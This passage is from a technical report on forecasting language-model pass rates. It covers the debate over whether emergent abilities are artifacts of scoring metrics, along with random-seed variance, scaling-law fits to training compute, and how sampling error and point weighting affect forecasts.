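| Generation | All problems reach 50% at generation 3 | Problems reach 50% evenly across generations 1 to 5 | Half reach 50% at generation 1, half at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2% | 12.3% | 25.0% |
| 2 | 10.0% | 30.3% | 45.1% |
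| 3 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 4 | 90.0% | 69.7% | 54.9% |
| 5 | 98.8% | 87.7% | 75.0% |

Progress looks sudden on the first benchmark and almost linear on the second. On the third, it appears to stall around generation 3, when the models can solve nearly all the easy problems but not yet the hard ones.

The product formula is also inaccurate when problems vary in difficulty. If a model's step accuracy is 80% on half the 20-step problems and 100% on the rest, its average step accuracy is 90%. Applying the formula to that average gives a pass rate of 12%, but the actual pass rate is 51%.

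The same averaging affects curves of success against task length. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord proposed that agents fail at a constant rate per unit of task length, so doubling the length squares the probability of success. If so, the longest task that an agent completes 80% of the time would be 3.1 times shorter than the longest it completes 50% of the time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR, which evaluates AI agents, found that it was four to six times shorter.

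Ord later concluded that the failure rate falls as a task goes on. Zhao shows that this does not follow from the curve, because a mix of tasks with constant but different failure rates can produce the same curve. A mix of difficulties slows the fall in failures over repeated attempts in the same way. Repeated runs give more information. If every task had a constant failure rate and the mix of difficulties were the same at every length, two runs would both pass a task of a given length as often as one run passes a task twice as long. But this comparison also assumes that the early steps are no harder in a long task, which was false in Zhao's experiments.

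### Low pass rates on small tests

At a step accuracy of 60%, a model would pass a 20-step task about once in 27,000 attempts. At 80%, it would pass about once in 87, a 300-fold improvement. On a test with 100 such problems, however, the model would almost certainly score zero at 60% step accuracy, and it would still score zero 31% of the time at 80%. A plot of these scores would look flat until step accuracy approached 90%.

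Scoring each step separately reveals the improvement without adding problems to the benchmark. A hundred tasks with 20 steps each provide 2,000 scores, enough to measure a step accuracy of 60% to within about one percentage point if errors are independent. Methods for estimating very low pass rates are useful when the steps are not scored individually.

### The case for emergent abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They collected dozens of cases in which scores stayed near random guessing and then rose well above it. They argued that nobody could have predicted the rise by extrapolation, because the earlier scores were flat.

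Arithmetic was a prominent case. BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of over 200 tasks, includes problems in three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 operations, at 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA models stayed near zero until 10^23 operations and 68 billion parameters. On four- and five-digit sums, scores rose only with the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

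Gaps in training compute between models account for part of this sharpness, because a gradual rise within a large gap would look like a jump. The largest GPT-3 model used almost 14 times as much training compute as the next largest. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, the Gopher family's scores rose from chance level to well above it between one model and another that used 43 times as much compute.

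Wei and colleagues warned that scoring only the final answer could hide gradual improvement. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that cross-entropy loss, which falls as the model gives the correct answer a higher probability, improved among small models whose scores were flat. They still considered this an incomplete explanation for sudden jumps in scores, because many jumps occurred on multiple-choice tasks and scores on three tasks with generated answers also jumped under metrics that give partial credit.

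### The case that the metric creates the jump

The main challenge came from *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023), which argued that a smooth fall in the error rate per token can look like a sudden new ability when the metric requires every token to be right. The paper used the product formula as an approximation and acknowledged that real token errors are not independent.

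"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested how scoring affects the trend by having four GPT-3 models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones, then scoring the same answers in two ways. Exact match jumped with model size when the answer had four or five digits. Token edit distance, the number of tokens that must be added, deleted or replaced to correct the answer, fell smoothly. If the answer has the right length, the expected distance is about L(1 − q), where L is the number of tokens and q is the accuracy per token, so it changes linearly with q.

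When they then tested the models on more problems, even the smallest model scored above chance by exact match, and accuracy fell by a roughly constant factor for each extra digit in the answer, as the product formula predicts. This is the strongest part of their evidence, because it kept the original metric and showed that the ability had seemed absent because the earlier tests had too few problems.

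The evidence for smoothness is weaker. Results from four model sizes cannot rule out a jump between sizes, and the largest model had 26 times as many parameters as the second largest. Partial credit can also reward something other than the skill being tested. For example, the last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two factors, so a model can learn to get it right without being able to multiply.

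Schaeffer and colleagues also found that exact match and multiple-choice accuracy accounted for more than 92% of the emergent abilities that Wei had labelled by hand in BIG-Bench. That share is hard to interpret without knowing how many tasks used these two metrics, which are natural choices for questions with one right answer. In a more direct test, the researchers deliberately produced apparent jumps by giving image classifiers credit only for classifying a whole set of handwritten digits correctly, even though the classifiers improved smoothly on single digits.

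Their analysis also weakens one of Wei and colleagues' objections, that scores still jumped under some partial-credit metrics. One of these metrics, BLEU, compares short word sequences and gives a zero if no four-word sequence matches the reference. In simulations, BLEU and ROUGE, another metric in that comparison, responded sharply to small changes in token accuracy, so a jump under either is weak evidence of a jump in the underlying skill.

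Schaeffer and colleagues did not claim that language models can never have emergent abilities. Even if their explanation is right, a rise in pass rate can still matter to users. Someone who needs 20 correct steps in a row gets little value from a model with 80% accuracy per step, but a great deal from one with 99%.

### Thresholds in pretraining loss

For *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models on the same body of text and compared their scores on 12 benchmarks with their pretraining loss (their loss on that text). Models with the same loss got about the same scores whatever their size. Scores improved from the start on eight benchmarks, but on MMLU, GSM8K and two similar Chinese benchmarks they stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then climbed gradually.

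For MMLU and its Chinese counterpart, C-Eval, they replaced accuracy with two continuous metrics, and the threshold remained under both. One was the probability the model gave to the correct option. The other was the Brier score, the squared error of the probabilities across all options.

The Brier score did improve above the threshold, but Du and colleagues explain why that need not mean progress. On four-option questions whose correct answers are evenly spread, a model that always puts all its probability on option A scores 1.5, and one that always splits its probability equally scores 0.75. Lower is better, so the second model does better although neither knows anything about the questions. Schaeffer and colleagues had used this metric to make several of LaMDA's jumps disappear. Du and colleagues suspect that only the largest LaMDA model beat an equal split on those tasks.

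Models may also have to learn to answer with a letter before their knowledge shows up in an MMLU score. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because scores on RACE, a reading test with a similar format, rose from the start.

The result shows a threshold but not a sudden leap in ability, because accuracy rose gradually once the loss was below 2.2. Even with a continuous metric, a forecaster with only weaker models would still have had no trend to extrapolate on MMLU. For GSM8K, where models write out a solution, Du and colleagues reported only exact match on the final answer. The same flat start could appear there even if accuracy on each step was improving, because the step accuracies multiply.

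### Success that depends on the random seed

Most scaling plots show one training run per model size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small models 200 times at each size, changing only the random seed. The models learned to add numbers with up to 35 digits and were tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the scores split into two clusters, with some runs generalising well to the longer numbers and others failing.

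As the models grew, the most common score jumped, but the average score and the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually. For example, if successful runs score 80%, failed runs score zero, and the chance of success rises steadily from 10% to 90% over five model sizes, the average climbs steadily from 8% to 72%. A plot with one run per size might instead show 0%, 0%, 80%, 80% and 80%. With different seeds, the jump could appear at a different model size.

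The clusters remained when the researchers replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst-predicted token in each answer, so pass/fail scoring did not create them. Success did become possible abruptly, once models had at least three layers or, in the experiments that varied width, at least two attention heads per layer. These sizes were well below those at which most runs succeeded.

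Training large models hundreds of times is too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues erased and retrained parts of Qwen2.5-0.5B with 80 random seeds. When 10% of the new training data came from MMLU, the scores formed one cluster near zero and another at 25% or above. The split again appeared in a continuous loss. But the models in the lower cluster didn't answer with a valid option, so this experiment mainly shows that whether a model learns the answer format can depend on the random seed. It doesn't show the same for multi-step reasoning.

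### What this settles for generated answers

The choice of metric is the better-supported explanation for sudden rises on generated, multi-step answers. Exact match requires many parts to be right at once, and the arithmetic experiments confirmed both the predicted effect of answer length and the low but non-zero scores of small models. Neither Du and colleagues nor Zhao and colleagues measured step accuracy in a full-sized language model writing mathematics or code. The addition experiment shows that a real split can occur in generated answers, but it used very small models and tested them on numbers longer than any in training.

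The arithmetic evidence has limits. Digits are easy to mark separately, but a program or proof has no fixed list of steps, and correct solutions can differ in length. A model could also lack one essential idea. Its accuracy on every other step might then improve for years without raising the pass rate. Once it learned the idea, the pass rate would rise suddenly, for reasons unrelated to multiplying the accuracies of individual steps.

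The product explanation does not apply to a multiple-choice question, which needs only one choice. The main evidence on these questions supports real thresholds. Wei and colleagues found that the probabilities of correct and incorrect options moved together across smaller models and separated only at a larger scale. A rising probability for the correct option therefore does not show that a model can tell it from the others. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, likewise concludes that metric choice explains some but not all reported jumps.

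Before treating a rise as sudden, a forecaster can check whether it still looks sudden with a continuous score, on a larger test set and when results are broken down by difficulty. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends similar checks and adds varying the prompt. If only one run per model size is available, the forecast should allow for the jump coming earlier or later with another seed.

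### Choosing a scale for the fit

The next table shows the 20-step tasks from the start of this section on two other scales. The log-odds are ln[p / (1 − p)].

| Step accuracy | Pass rate | −ln(pass rate) | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.004% | 10.22 | −10.22 |
| 80% | 1.2% | 4.46 | −4.45 |
| 90% | 12.2% | 2.11 | −1.98 |
| 95% | 35.8% | 1.03 | −0.58 |
| 97.5% | 60.3% | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| 98.75% | 77.8% | 0.25 | 1.25 |

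The raw pass rate is the easiest to interpret. Its trend can be nearly straight over a limited range when problem difficulties are evenly spread, but not near 0% or 100%.

Taking logs turns the product into a sum, −ln(p) = L · (−ln q), so doubling the number of steps doubles −ln(p). If the step error falls as a power law, −ln(p) follows nearly the same power law and is almost a straight line on a log-log plot. In the table, −ln(p) roughly halves from row to row, as the step error does. The fitted laws for pass rates and training compute use −ln(p). A plot of ln(p) is straight when the pass rate grows by a constant factor, but it flattens as the rate approaches 100%.

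Converting scores to log-odds straightens a logistic curve and treats rare successes and rare failures alike. It does not straighten the multi-step example, where the gains shrink from 5.8 to 0.8, or an average over problems of mixed difficulty. In the benchmark whose problems reach 50% at points spread evenly across five generations, the odds of passing each problem multiply by 9 per generation, but the odds calculated from the average score multiply by only 2.3 to 3.1.

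A forecaster can calculate step accuracy q from a pass rate p as q = p^(1/L), where L is the number of steps, if L is known and the steps are independent and equally hard. A 12% pass rate implies 90% step accuracy with 20 steps and 95% with 40. When step accuracy is high, a wrong value of L multiplies every estimated error rate by roughly the same factor, so on a log scale it changes the trend's level more than its slope. Scoring the parts of each answer separately avoids these assumptions about the steps. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) ranks agents by the share of marking criteria they meet, because this separates models that complete most of a task from those that fail outright. It also reports pass@k and pass^k.

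An observed score of zero has no finite value on a log scale, and neither zero nor 100% has one on a log-odds scale. Dropping the zeros biases the trend, because only the lucky tests of weak models remain. With a true pass rate of 1% and 100 independent answers per test, 37% of tests give zero, and the rest average 1.6%. A common fix adds half a success and half a failure to the counts, but the plotted value then depends on how many answers were sampled. Zero out of 100 gives log-odds of −5.3, while zero out of 1,000 gives −7.6.

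Fitting the curve to the numbers of passes and failures is safer because it avoids taking the log of an observed zero and weights each point suitably. With 100 independent answers, the standard error of the log-odds is about 0.2 at a pass rate of 50% and 1.0 at 1% or 99%, so an ordinary straight-line fit to the log-odds would give the noisiest scores far too much influence.

### The mean of logs and the log of the mean

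A benchmark's pass rate averages probabilities, whereas cross-entropy loss averages their logs. For two problems with success probabilities of 0.9 and 0.001, the mean probability is 45%, and its natural log is −0.80. The mean of the two logs is −3.51, which corresponds to a probability of 3%. Because the log function is concave, the mean of the logs is always below the log of the mean unless all the probabilities are equal.

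The two measures can also give different trends. If the hard problem improves from 0.001 to 0.01, the average pass rate rises by less than half a percentage point, but the probability implied by the mean log triples from 3.0% to 9.5%. The mean log can show progress on hard problems that barely changes the benchmark score, but one nearly impossible problem can also dominate its trend.

Schaeffer and colleagues swapped the logarithm and the mean when they derived the product formula, an approximation that they said "would make most mathematicians cry". The swap fails for individual pass/fail marks, because a single wrong answer makes the mean of the logarithms minus infinity. The formula does not need the swap, since it follows directly from the independence of the steps when every problem has the same step accuracy.

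To predict a benchmark score from loss, a forecaster should convert each problem's loss to a success probability and then average the probabilities. In the two-problem example, converting the average loss instead would give 3%, although the model passes 45% of the time.

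## Fitting pass rates to training compute

A developer may want to predict a model's pass rate before paying for a training run of 10^23 FLOP (floating-point operations, the usual unit of training compute). The standard method is to train several smaller models with the same recipe, measure their pass rates under one protocol, fit a formula relating pass rate to compute, and extrapolate to the planned run. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains an early and influential forecast of this kind.

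### The GPT-4 forecast

OpenAI forecast GPT-4's performance on HumanEval from models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute, and recorded the forecast before the training run ended. The formula was a power law for the average log pass rate:

average of −ln(pᵢ) = A · C^(−α)

A pass rate of zero has no logarithm, so OpenAI used only problems that every model in the fit solved at least once in a large number of samples, and left out the 15 hardest. It sorted the other 149 into six groups by how well the smaller models did on them and made a forecast for each group. Performance on individual problems sometimes got worse as models grew, and averaging over a group smooths out these reversals.

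The forecast for the third-easiest group, the only one the report plots, was very accurate. The forecasts for four other groups were almost as accurate. GPT-4 fell short of the forecast on the easiest group, and OpenAI did not explain why. The formula sets no minimum failure rate, so it implies that pass rates approach 100% as compute grows. Even a few persistent failures on easy problems would put a model below the forecast.

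Predicting an average log pass rate with 15 problems omitted was a narrower achievement than forecasting the full HumanEval score, which was 67.0% for GPT-4. The omitted problems alone could change that score by 9 points, depending on whether the model solves all or none of them. The average log pass rate also differs from the log of the average pass rate, so it does not give the score directly. Outsiders cannot refit the law, because OpenAI published neither GPT-4's training compute nor its size.

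*Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs* (2025) took the grouping further. It trained a series of increasingly large models and clustered problems whose scores changed in similar ways along the series. A single formula is more likely to fit the scores in one cluster than those of a whole benchmark.

### Building the ladder

Fitting pass rates to training compute assumes that the models differ only in compute, so they should have the same training data, architecture and ratio of training tokens to parameters. Their scores should also come from the same test protocol, with the same k.

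Small models need more careful tuning than large ones. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws for pretraining loss to models with 4 to 34 million parameters. At each size, they tried several combinations of hyperparameters (settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate) and kept the best. No scaling law was visible when they tried 4 combinations. With 64 it was visible but imprecise, and it was accurate only with 256. About 8% of randomly chosen combinations came close to the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28% at 134 million.

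Poor tuning tends to lower the scores of the smallest models most, which makes the trend look too steep and the forecast for the large model too high. Tuning small models takes relatively little compute, since a single run at one billion parameters uses about as much as 1,024 runs at 34 million.

Before trusting the scaling law, the forecaster should backtest it over the same proportional increase in compute as the real forecast. If the available models were trained with 10^19 to 10^22 FLOP and the target is 10^23, the forecaster can fit the law to the models up to 10^21 and predict the score of the one at 10^22. The formula and any rule for excluding models should be chosen before looking at the held-out score. One held-out model gives only one test, so it helps to repeat the backtest on several benchmarks and with several cut-offs.

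### Three laws for the Pythia models

In their pretraining study, Schaeffer and colleagues tested three laws for pass@k on Pythia, a family of openly released models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They used checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) whose training compute spanned a factor of about 100,000. Each checkpoint made many attempts at each of 128 problems from GSM8K and 128 from MATH.

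| Law | Formula for −ln(pass@k) |
|---|---|
| Compute | E + A · C^(−α) |
| Parameters and tokens | E + A · M^(−β) + B · T^(−γ) |
| Reference likelihood | E + A · (−ln G)^κ |

M is the number of parameters, T is the number of training tokens, and G is the average probability that the model gives to the benchmark's written solutions. E is the floor, usually called the irreducible term. Each law has its own constants, fitted separately for each k.

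The constants of the compute law change a great deal with k:

| | GSM8K, k = 1 | GSM8K, k = 10,000 | MATH, k = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irreducible term E | about 2 | about 0 | about 0.45 |
| Ceiling on pass@k implied by E | 14% | 100% | 64% |
| Exponent α | 0.12 | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| Reduction in the rest of −ln(pass@k) from ten times the compute | 24% | 58% | 74% |

On GSM8K, E is close to zero by about k = 100. With many attempts, even rare successes count, so the apparent ceiling disappears and the curve becomes steeper. An exponent measured at k = 1 is therefore a poor predictor of progress at k = 10,000.

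The ceilings apply at most to this model family. Models trained on other data have long since passed 14% on GSM8K and 64% on MATH, so E is not a limit on what language models in general can do.

For the backtests, Schaeffer and colleagues held out the checkpoint with the most training compute, the 12-billion-parameter model after 300 billion tokens (about 2.2 × 10^22 FLOP). They fitted the compute law to checkpoints with less compute, raising the compute limit step by step. Forecasts became reliable only when the fit included checkpoints within about two orders of magnitude of the target's compute at k = 1 and k = 100, and within about one and a half orders at k = 10,000. When the fit included only checkpoints further from the target, errors grew and the fitted constants were unstable.

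Even within that range, the error in −ln(pass@k) levelled off at about 10% for the two smaller values of k. An error of this size gives a forecast of 47% or 54% when the true pass rate is 50%, and 3.7% or 6.7% when it is 5%.

OpenAI's HumanEval forecast spanned at least three orders of magnitude of training compute. It covered only problems with measurable pass rates, and its models were "trained in similar ways" to GPT-4. The Pythia checkpoints are a harder test because they came from unfinished runs with widely varying ratios of tokens to parameters. Unfinished runs miss the reduction in learning rate that developers usually make towards the end of training. In the small-model experiments, adding that reduction cut the squared error of the loss forecast by 98%.

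### What the other two laws add

Splitting compute into parameters and tokens improved the fit to the Pythia data but did not clearly improve the forecasts. The largest checkpoint still had a comparatively large error, even when the fit included it.

The two laws are closely connected. Training compute is roughly 6 · M · T, so a developer with a fixed budget can choose a larger model or more tokens. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that the best choice at every budget turns the parameters-and-tokens law into the compute law, with the same E and

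α = 1 / (1/β + 1/γ)

If β and γ are both 0.5, α is 0.25. The compute law therefore describes models that divide their compute well. For a model with r times the best number of parameters, and so 1/r times the best number of tokens, the part of −ln(pass@k) above E is larger by a factor of

[γ · r^(−β) + β · r^γ] / (β + γ)

With both exponents at 0.5, a model that is a tenth of the right size for its compute budget has a factor of 1.74. It scores no better than a well-proportioned model trained with about 11% of the compute. Developers often train small models on extra tokens because they are cheaper to run. Comparing such a model with well-proportioned ones by compute alone would make progress look slower than it is.

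The reference-likelihood law had the most stable constants. On GSM8K they were stable even when the fit stopped five orders of magnitude below the target model's compute, but on MATH the exponent was stable over only about two orders of magnitude. The law's forecasts were about as accurate as those of the other laws, slightly better at small k and slightly worse at large k. The law also needs G for the target model, which the forecaster has to predict from compute because it can't be measured before training.

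### Fitting the score directly

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, used a simpler formula with no irreducible term:

−ln Q = A / C^α

Q is the pass rate or, for multiple-choice tests, the score rescaled so that random guessing counts as zero. The formula assumes that enough compute would bring the score to 100%, but the paper also gives a version with a lower ceiling for benchmarks that contain errors. Its experiments used models with up to 17 billion parameters, trained on a mixture of web text, code and mathematical reasoning and tested on 12 benchmarks.

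The main test used fits to the scores of models trained with 3 × 10^18 to 6 × 10^21 FLOP, at 20 tokens per parameter, to forecast the scores of models with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The table gives the average error in percentage points, with the error relative to the true score in brackets. LBPP is a set of Python problems. The "bent" law joins two power laws at a fitted point.

| Benchmark | Simple power law | Bent law |
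|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 5.6 (9.7%) | 8.1 (13.9%) |
| HumanEval | 1.7 (5.1%) | 2.9 (8.3%) |
| LBPP | 1.5 (13.4%) | 0.7 (6.7%) |
| Average of all 12 | 2.0 (4.7%) | 2.5 (5.0%) |

The HumanEval prediction is about as accurate as a benchmark of 164 problems allows. The two error figures imply scores of around 33%, and a score of 33% on that many problems has a standard error of 3.7 points as an estimate of performance on new problems. GSM8K is much larger, so sampling noise cannot explain most of its 5.6-point error. The LBPP error is small in points but large relative to scores of about 11%.

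These results are good, but the extrapolation covers a factor of only 6.7, so they do not contradict the larger errors found on Pythia over longer ranges.

To cover repeated attempts, Krajewski and colleagues add k to the formula:

ln(−ln Q) = ln A + α · ln C + β · ln k + δ · ln C · ln k

Here α and β are negative, because more compute and more attempts both reduce −ln Q. The last term lets the factor by which extra compute reduces −ln Q vary with k. In their HumanEval data, extra attempts helped more as compute grew, which agrees with the Pythia exponent rising with k. They fitted the formula to runs below 6 × 10^21 FLOP with k up to 32, and the average error on the remaining data was 2.8 points.

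Their law for parameters and tokens also has no irreducible term. Its average error was 1.8 points on held-out runs, which had either the most compute or 160 tokens per parameter.

### Going through the loss

The main alternative is to predict a loss from compute, usually the loss on the correct answers, and then predict the score from that loss. This is attractive because loss follows smooth laws over wide ranges of compute. Marin, an open project for training language models, built a ladder of training runs called Delphi. The model card Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens* reports a forecast registered in advance for Delphi's largest run, at 10^23 FLOP. The forecast came within 0.2% of the final loss and used 300 times less compute than the run.

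The second stage is harder. Krajewski and colleagues compared both approaches on their own models, again forecasting runs above 6 × 10^21 FLOP:

| Method | Average error on held-out models | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, simple power law | 1.5 points | 2.0% |
| Direct, bent law | 2.0 points | 2.7% |
| Through loss, straight line | 4.4 points | 6.7% |
| Through loss, logistic curve | 4.7 points | 6.4% |

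The paper attributes the two-stage methods' worse forecasts to compounding error, since an error in the predicted loss carries over into the predicted score. It also reports that two-stage fits often match the training data better than direct fits and still forecast worse. In its averages, however, both two-stage methods fit the training data less closely than the direct methods. Part of the difference in forecasts may therefore come from two-stage curves that described these benchmarks poorly.

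The comparison also provides little evidence about generated answers. The simple power law's relative error in this comparison is less than half its average over all 12 benchmarks in the earlier test, which suggests that some of the harder benchmarks are missing. The loss on the correct option is a natural intermediate quantity for multiple-choice questions, but it is much less clear which text to measure the loss on when a coding problem has many valid solutions.

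A direct fit can fail too. On the same Delphi ladder, the 10^23 FLOP model scored 25.9% on GSM8K. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) found that a standard curve fitted to scores against compute gave a forecast 12 points too low, even when the fit included models up to 10^22 FLOP. Scores on the ladder had stayed near zero until about 10^22 FLOP, so there was almost no trend to extrapolate. By contrast, Krajewski and colleagues' models had mathematical reasoning in their training data, and their fit used only scores clearly above guessing.

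### How often downstream laws hold

The strongest evidence against such laws comes from *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025), which re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier scaling study. Only 18 tasks (39%) had scores that followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the pretraining loss. On the others, scores fell as the loss improved, changed direction, jumped, scattered widely or showed no trend.

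They also found that small changes in the set-up could change the conclusion. On CoQA, a question-answering task, models trained on one body of text seemed to improve faster than models trained on another, but the order reversed when the researchers measured loss on code instead of web text. They then compared ten tasks that two research groups had both used, and three showed clearly different trends between the groups. CommonsenseQA followed a clean scaling law in one group's data but a curve that changed direction in the other's, where the questions had fewer answer choices. BoolQ seemed to have no trend in one group's data only because the models covered too narrow a range of loss.

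The 39% success rate from Lourie and colleagues is for laws that predict score from loss, not for pass@k laws. They counted an S-shaped rise as a failure because it is hard to extrapolate. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, none of the 46 tasks required the model to generate an answer.

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) attributes the unpredictability of multiple-choice scores to the probability that models assign to wrong options, which can rise along with the probability of the correct one. Pass rates on generated answers do not depend on a short list of wrong options, so they may be easier to predict, but nobody has tested this on a comparable range of tasks.

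The favourable results from Krajewski and colleagues also have conditions. When they trained on a general web collection alone, the law still fitted eight benchmarks, but scores on code and mathematics stayed at chance. They also report that extrapolation is reliable only above a compute threshold that varies by task. Both groups' findings are consistent with laws that work for one training recipe on some benchmarks, so a forecaster has to show by backtesting that the law works for the benchmark in question.

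A scaling law can also go out of date. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used several thousand models to estimate the score attainable with a given amount of pretraining compute, then checked the estimates against later releases. The estimates remained good on four of six benchmarks, but in mathematical reasoning the score attainable with the same compute kept rising.

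### Learned forecasters

Because no single formula fits every task, some researchers train a model to make the forecast. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) trains a small neural network on 144 pretraining runs. The network predicts the accuracies in the rest of a new run from those in the first 20% and from the probabilities that the language model gives to individual tokens of ordinary text.

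Across 66 tasks, the network's average error was 2.0 points, compared with 3.6 for logistic curves that map loss to accuracy, even though the logistic curves were given the true future loss. The network also predicts a range for each score, and its 80% ranges contained 77.6% of the results. About nine-tenths of the improvement came from learning how accuracy curves develop, and the rest came from the token probabilities.

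Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, kept a simple power law but changed the input. They ran a model over expert-written solutions and recorded statistics such as how often the expert's next token was among the model's five most likely. This is close to the reference-likelihood law, but with about 80 statistics to choose from instead of one. From early checkpoints of one 7-billion-parameter model, they forecast its accuracy after about 18 times as much training. The average error over ten multiple-choice benchmarks was 2.4 points, compared with 5.9 for a fit to loss and 5.5 for a fit to compute. The new method was the most accurate on five of the ten.

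General-purpose language models can also make such forecasts. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) showed 11 of them the settings, code and first 20% of real training runs. On a scale where 0 is as good as repeating the last value and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.66 on smooth loss curves and the best curve-fitting method scored 0.62. On noisy reward curves from reinforcement learning, the scores were 0.43 and 0.13. No method reliably identified runs that were going to fail.

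All three studies forecast the rest of a run that has already begun. Only the last includes results from reinforcement learning, and none tests a pass@k forecast for a larger model made before its training starts. They are most useful for deciding whether to continue a run, and a direct law is still simpler for planning one.

### How sampling error reaches the forecast

Suppose two models trained with 10^21 and 10^22 FLOP pass 10% and 20% of HumanEval, with one run each. Then −ln(p) is 2.30 for the first model and 1.61 for the second, so under the direct law, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies −ln(p) by 0.70. Another tenfold increase brings it to 1.12, which gives a forecast pass rate of 32% at 10^23 FLOP.

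With 164 problems, the first score has a standard error of 2.3 points. If the score were one standard error higher, at 12.3%, the trend would be flatter and the forecast would be 29%. If it were one standard error lower, at 7.7%, the trend would be steeper and the forecast would be 36%.

The second score matters more. Its standard error is 3.1 points, and moving it by that much shifts the forecast to 25% or 39%. Writing y for −ln(p), the forecast is

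ln y₃ = 2 · ln y₂ − ln y₁

so an error in ln y₂ counts twice. If the two errors are independent, the forecast has a standard error of 8 points and a 95% interval from 18% to 48%. The next table shows how this changes with the design. It assumes that the direct law is exact, which puts a model at 10^20 FLOP at 3.7%.

| Ladder | Problems | Target | Forecast | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 and 10^22 | 164 | 10^23 | 32% | 8 points |
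| 10^21 and 10^22 | 164 | 10^24 | 46% | 13 points |
| 10^20 and 10^22 | 164 | 10^23 | 32% | 6 points |
| 10^21 and 10^22 | 656 | 10^23 | 32% | 4 points |

A wider range of training compute makes the fitted slope less sensitive to errors in the scores. Testing both models on the same problems also makes the slope more precise if their results are positively correlated. With a correlation of 0.5, the 8 points in the first row fall to 6.

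None of these figures accounts for uncertainty about the formula. If the law has an irreducible term of 1, the pass rate is capped at 37%, but the curve can still pass exactly through the two scores of 10% and 20%. This capped curve gives 28% at 10^23 FLOP, close to the direct law's 32%, but 35% at 10^25 FLOP, where the direct law gives 58%. Two scores are not enough to tell which curve is right, and a longer series of noisy scores may not be either.

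Lourie and colleagues saw the same problem when fitting loss. They repeated a fit on independent sets of 128 training runs at four model sizes. The curves agreed near the data, but the estimated irreducible term varied widely. That term determines most of a long-range forecast, so it is sensible to publish forecasts both with and without it.

Besides varying with the answers sampled, scores fluctuate from one checkpoint to the next within a training run. *Signal and Noise* (2025) measured this fluctuation and, using 465 models and 30 benchmarks, found that benchmarks with larger fluctuations had larger errors in scaling-law forecasts. Averaging the scores of several late checkpoints can reduce this noise.

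### Points near zero and unequal precision

Krajewski and colleagues fitted their trend only to runs that scored at least five points above random guessing, because lower scores tended to vary more. Such a rule biases the trend the same way dropping zeros does.

For example, the 10^20 FLOP model in the table has a true pass rate of 3.7%. A rule that requires an observed score of at least 5% would keep it in only 16% of tests, and its average score in those tests is 6.1%. If we use that average and the other two models' exact scores of 10% and 20%, an ordinary straight-line fit to ln(−ln p) forecasts about 28% for 10^23 FLOP instead of 32%, because the inflated low score flattens the trend.

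The forecaster can avoid this bias by setting a compute cut-off before seeing the scores. Luck in a model's score then doesn't affect whether the model is included. Some cut-off may still be necessary, since the weakest models may not follow the law. Leaving out hard problems, as OpenAI did, instead produces a forecast for an easier benchmark.

An ordinary fit also treats every point as equally precise, which they are not. The standard error of ln(−ln p) is roughly the standard error of p divided by p · (−ln p). For one run on 164 problems, this gives:

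| Pass rate | Standard error of the score | Standard error of ln(−ln p) | Suitable weight, with 20% set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.7 points | 0.11 | 0.73 |
| 20% | 3.1 points | 0.10 | 1 |
| 50% | 3.9 points | 0.11 | 0.74 |
| 90% | 2.3 points | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 99% | 0.8 points | 0.78 | 0.02 |

Points near 100% are the least reliable on this scale. One extra failure shifts the score of a model at 95% about six times as far as one extra pass shifts the score of a model at 20%. The strongest model on the ladder also has the most influence on the forecast, so if all points are weighted equally, the result can depend on two or three problems.

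Equal weights also add a bias. Because ln(−ln p) is convex below a pass rate of about 37% and concave above it, chance errors make weak models look slightly weaker on average and strong models slightly stronger. This steepens the trend and raises the forecast. The effect is small with hundreds of problems, but it can matter on a set as small as AIME.

For pass@1 with one run per problem, fitting the law to the counts of passes and failures gives each model a suitable weight. For larger k, or with repeated runs, the tester can resample the problems, calculate the variance of each model's score, and weight each score by the inverse of its variance.

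Weighting points by sampling error alone can give some of them too much weight. Suppose heavy sampling reduces one model's standard error to 0.5 points, while another's is 2 points. Their weights would then differ by a factor of 16. But if retraining either model with a new random seed would typically change its score by 2 points, the total variances are 4.25 and 8, and the weights should differ by a factor of less than two. This variation can be measured on the Delphi ladder, which has three models trained with different seeds at every compute level below the largest.

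## Forecasting when smaller models score near zero

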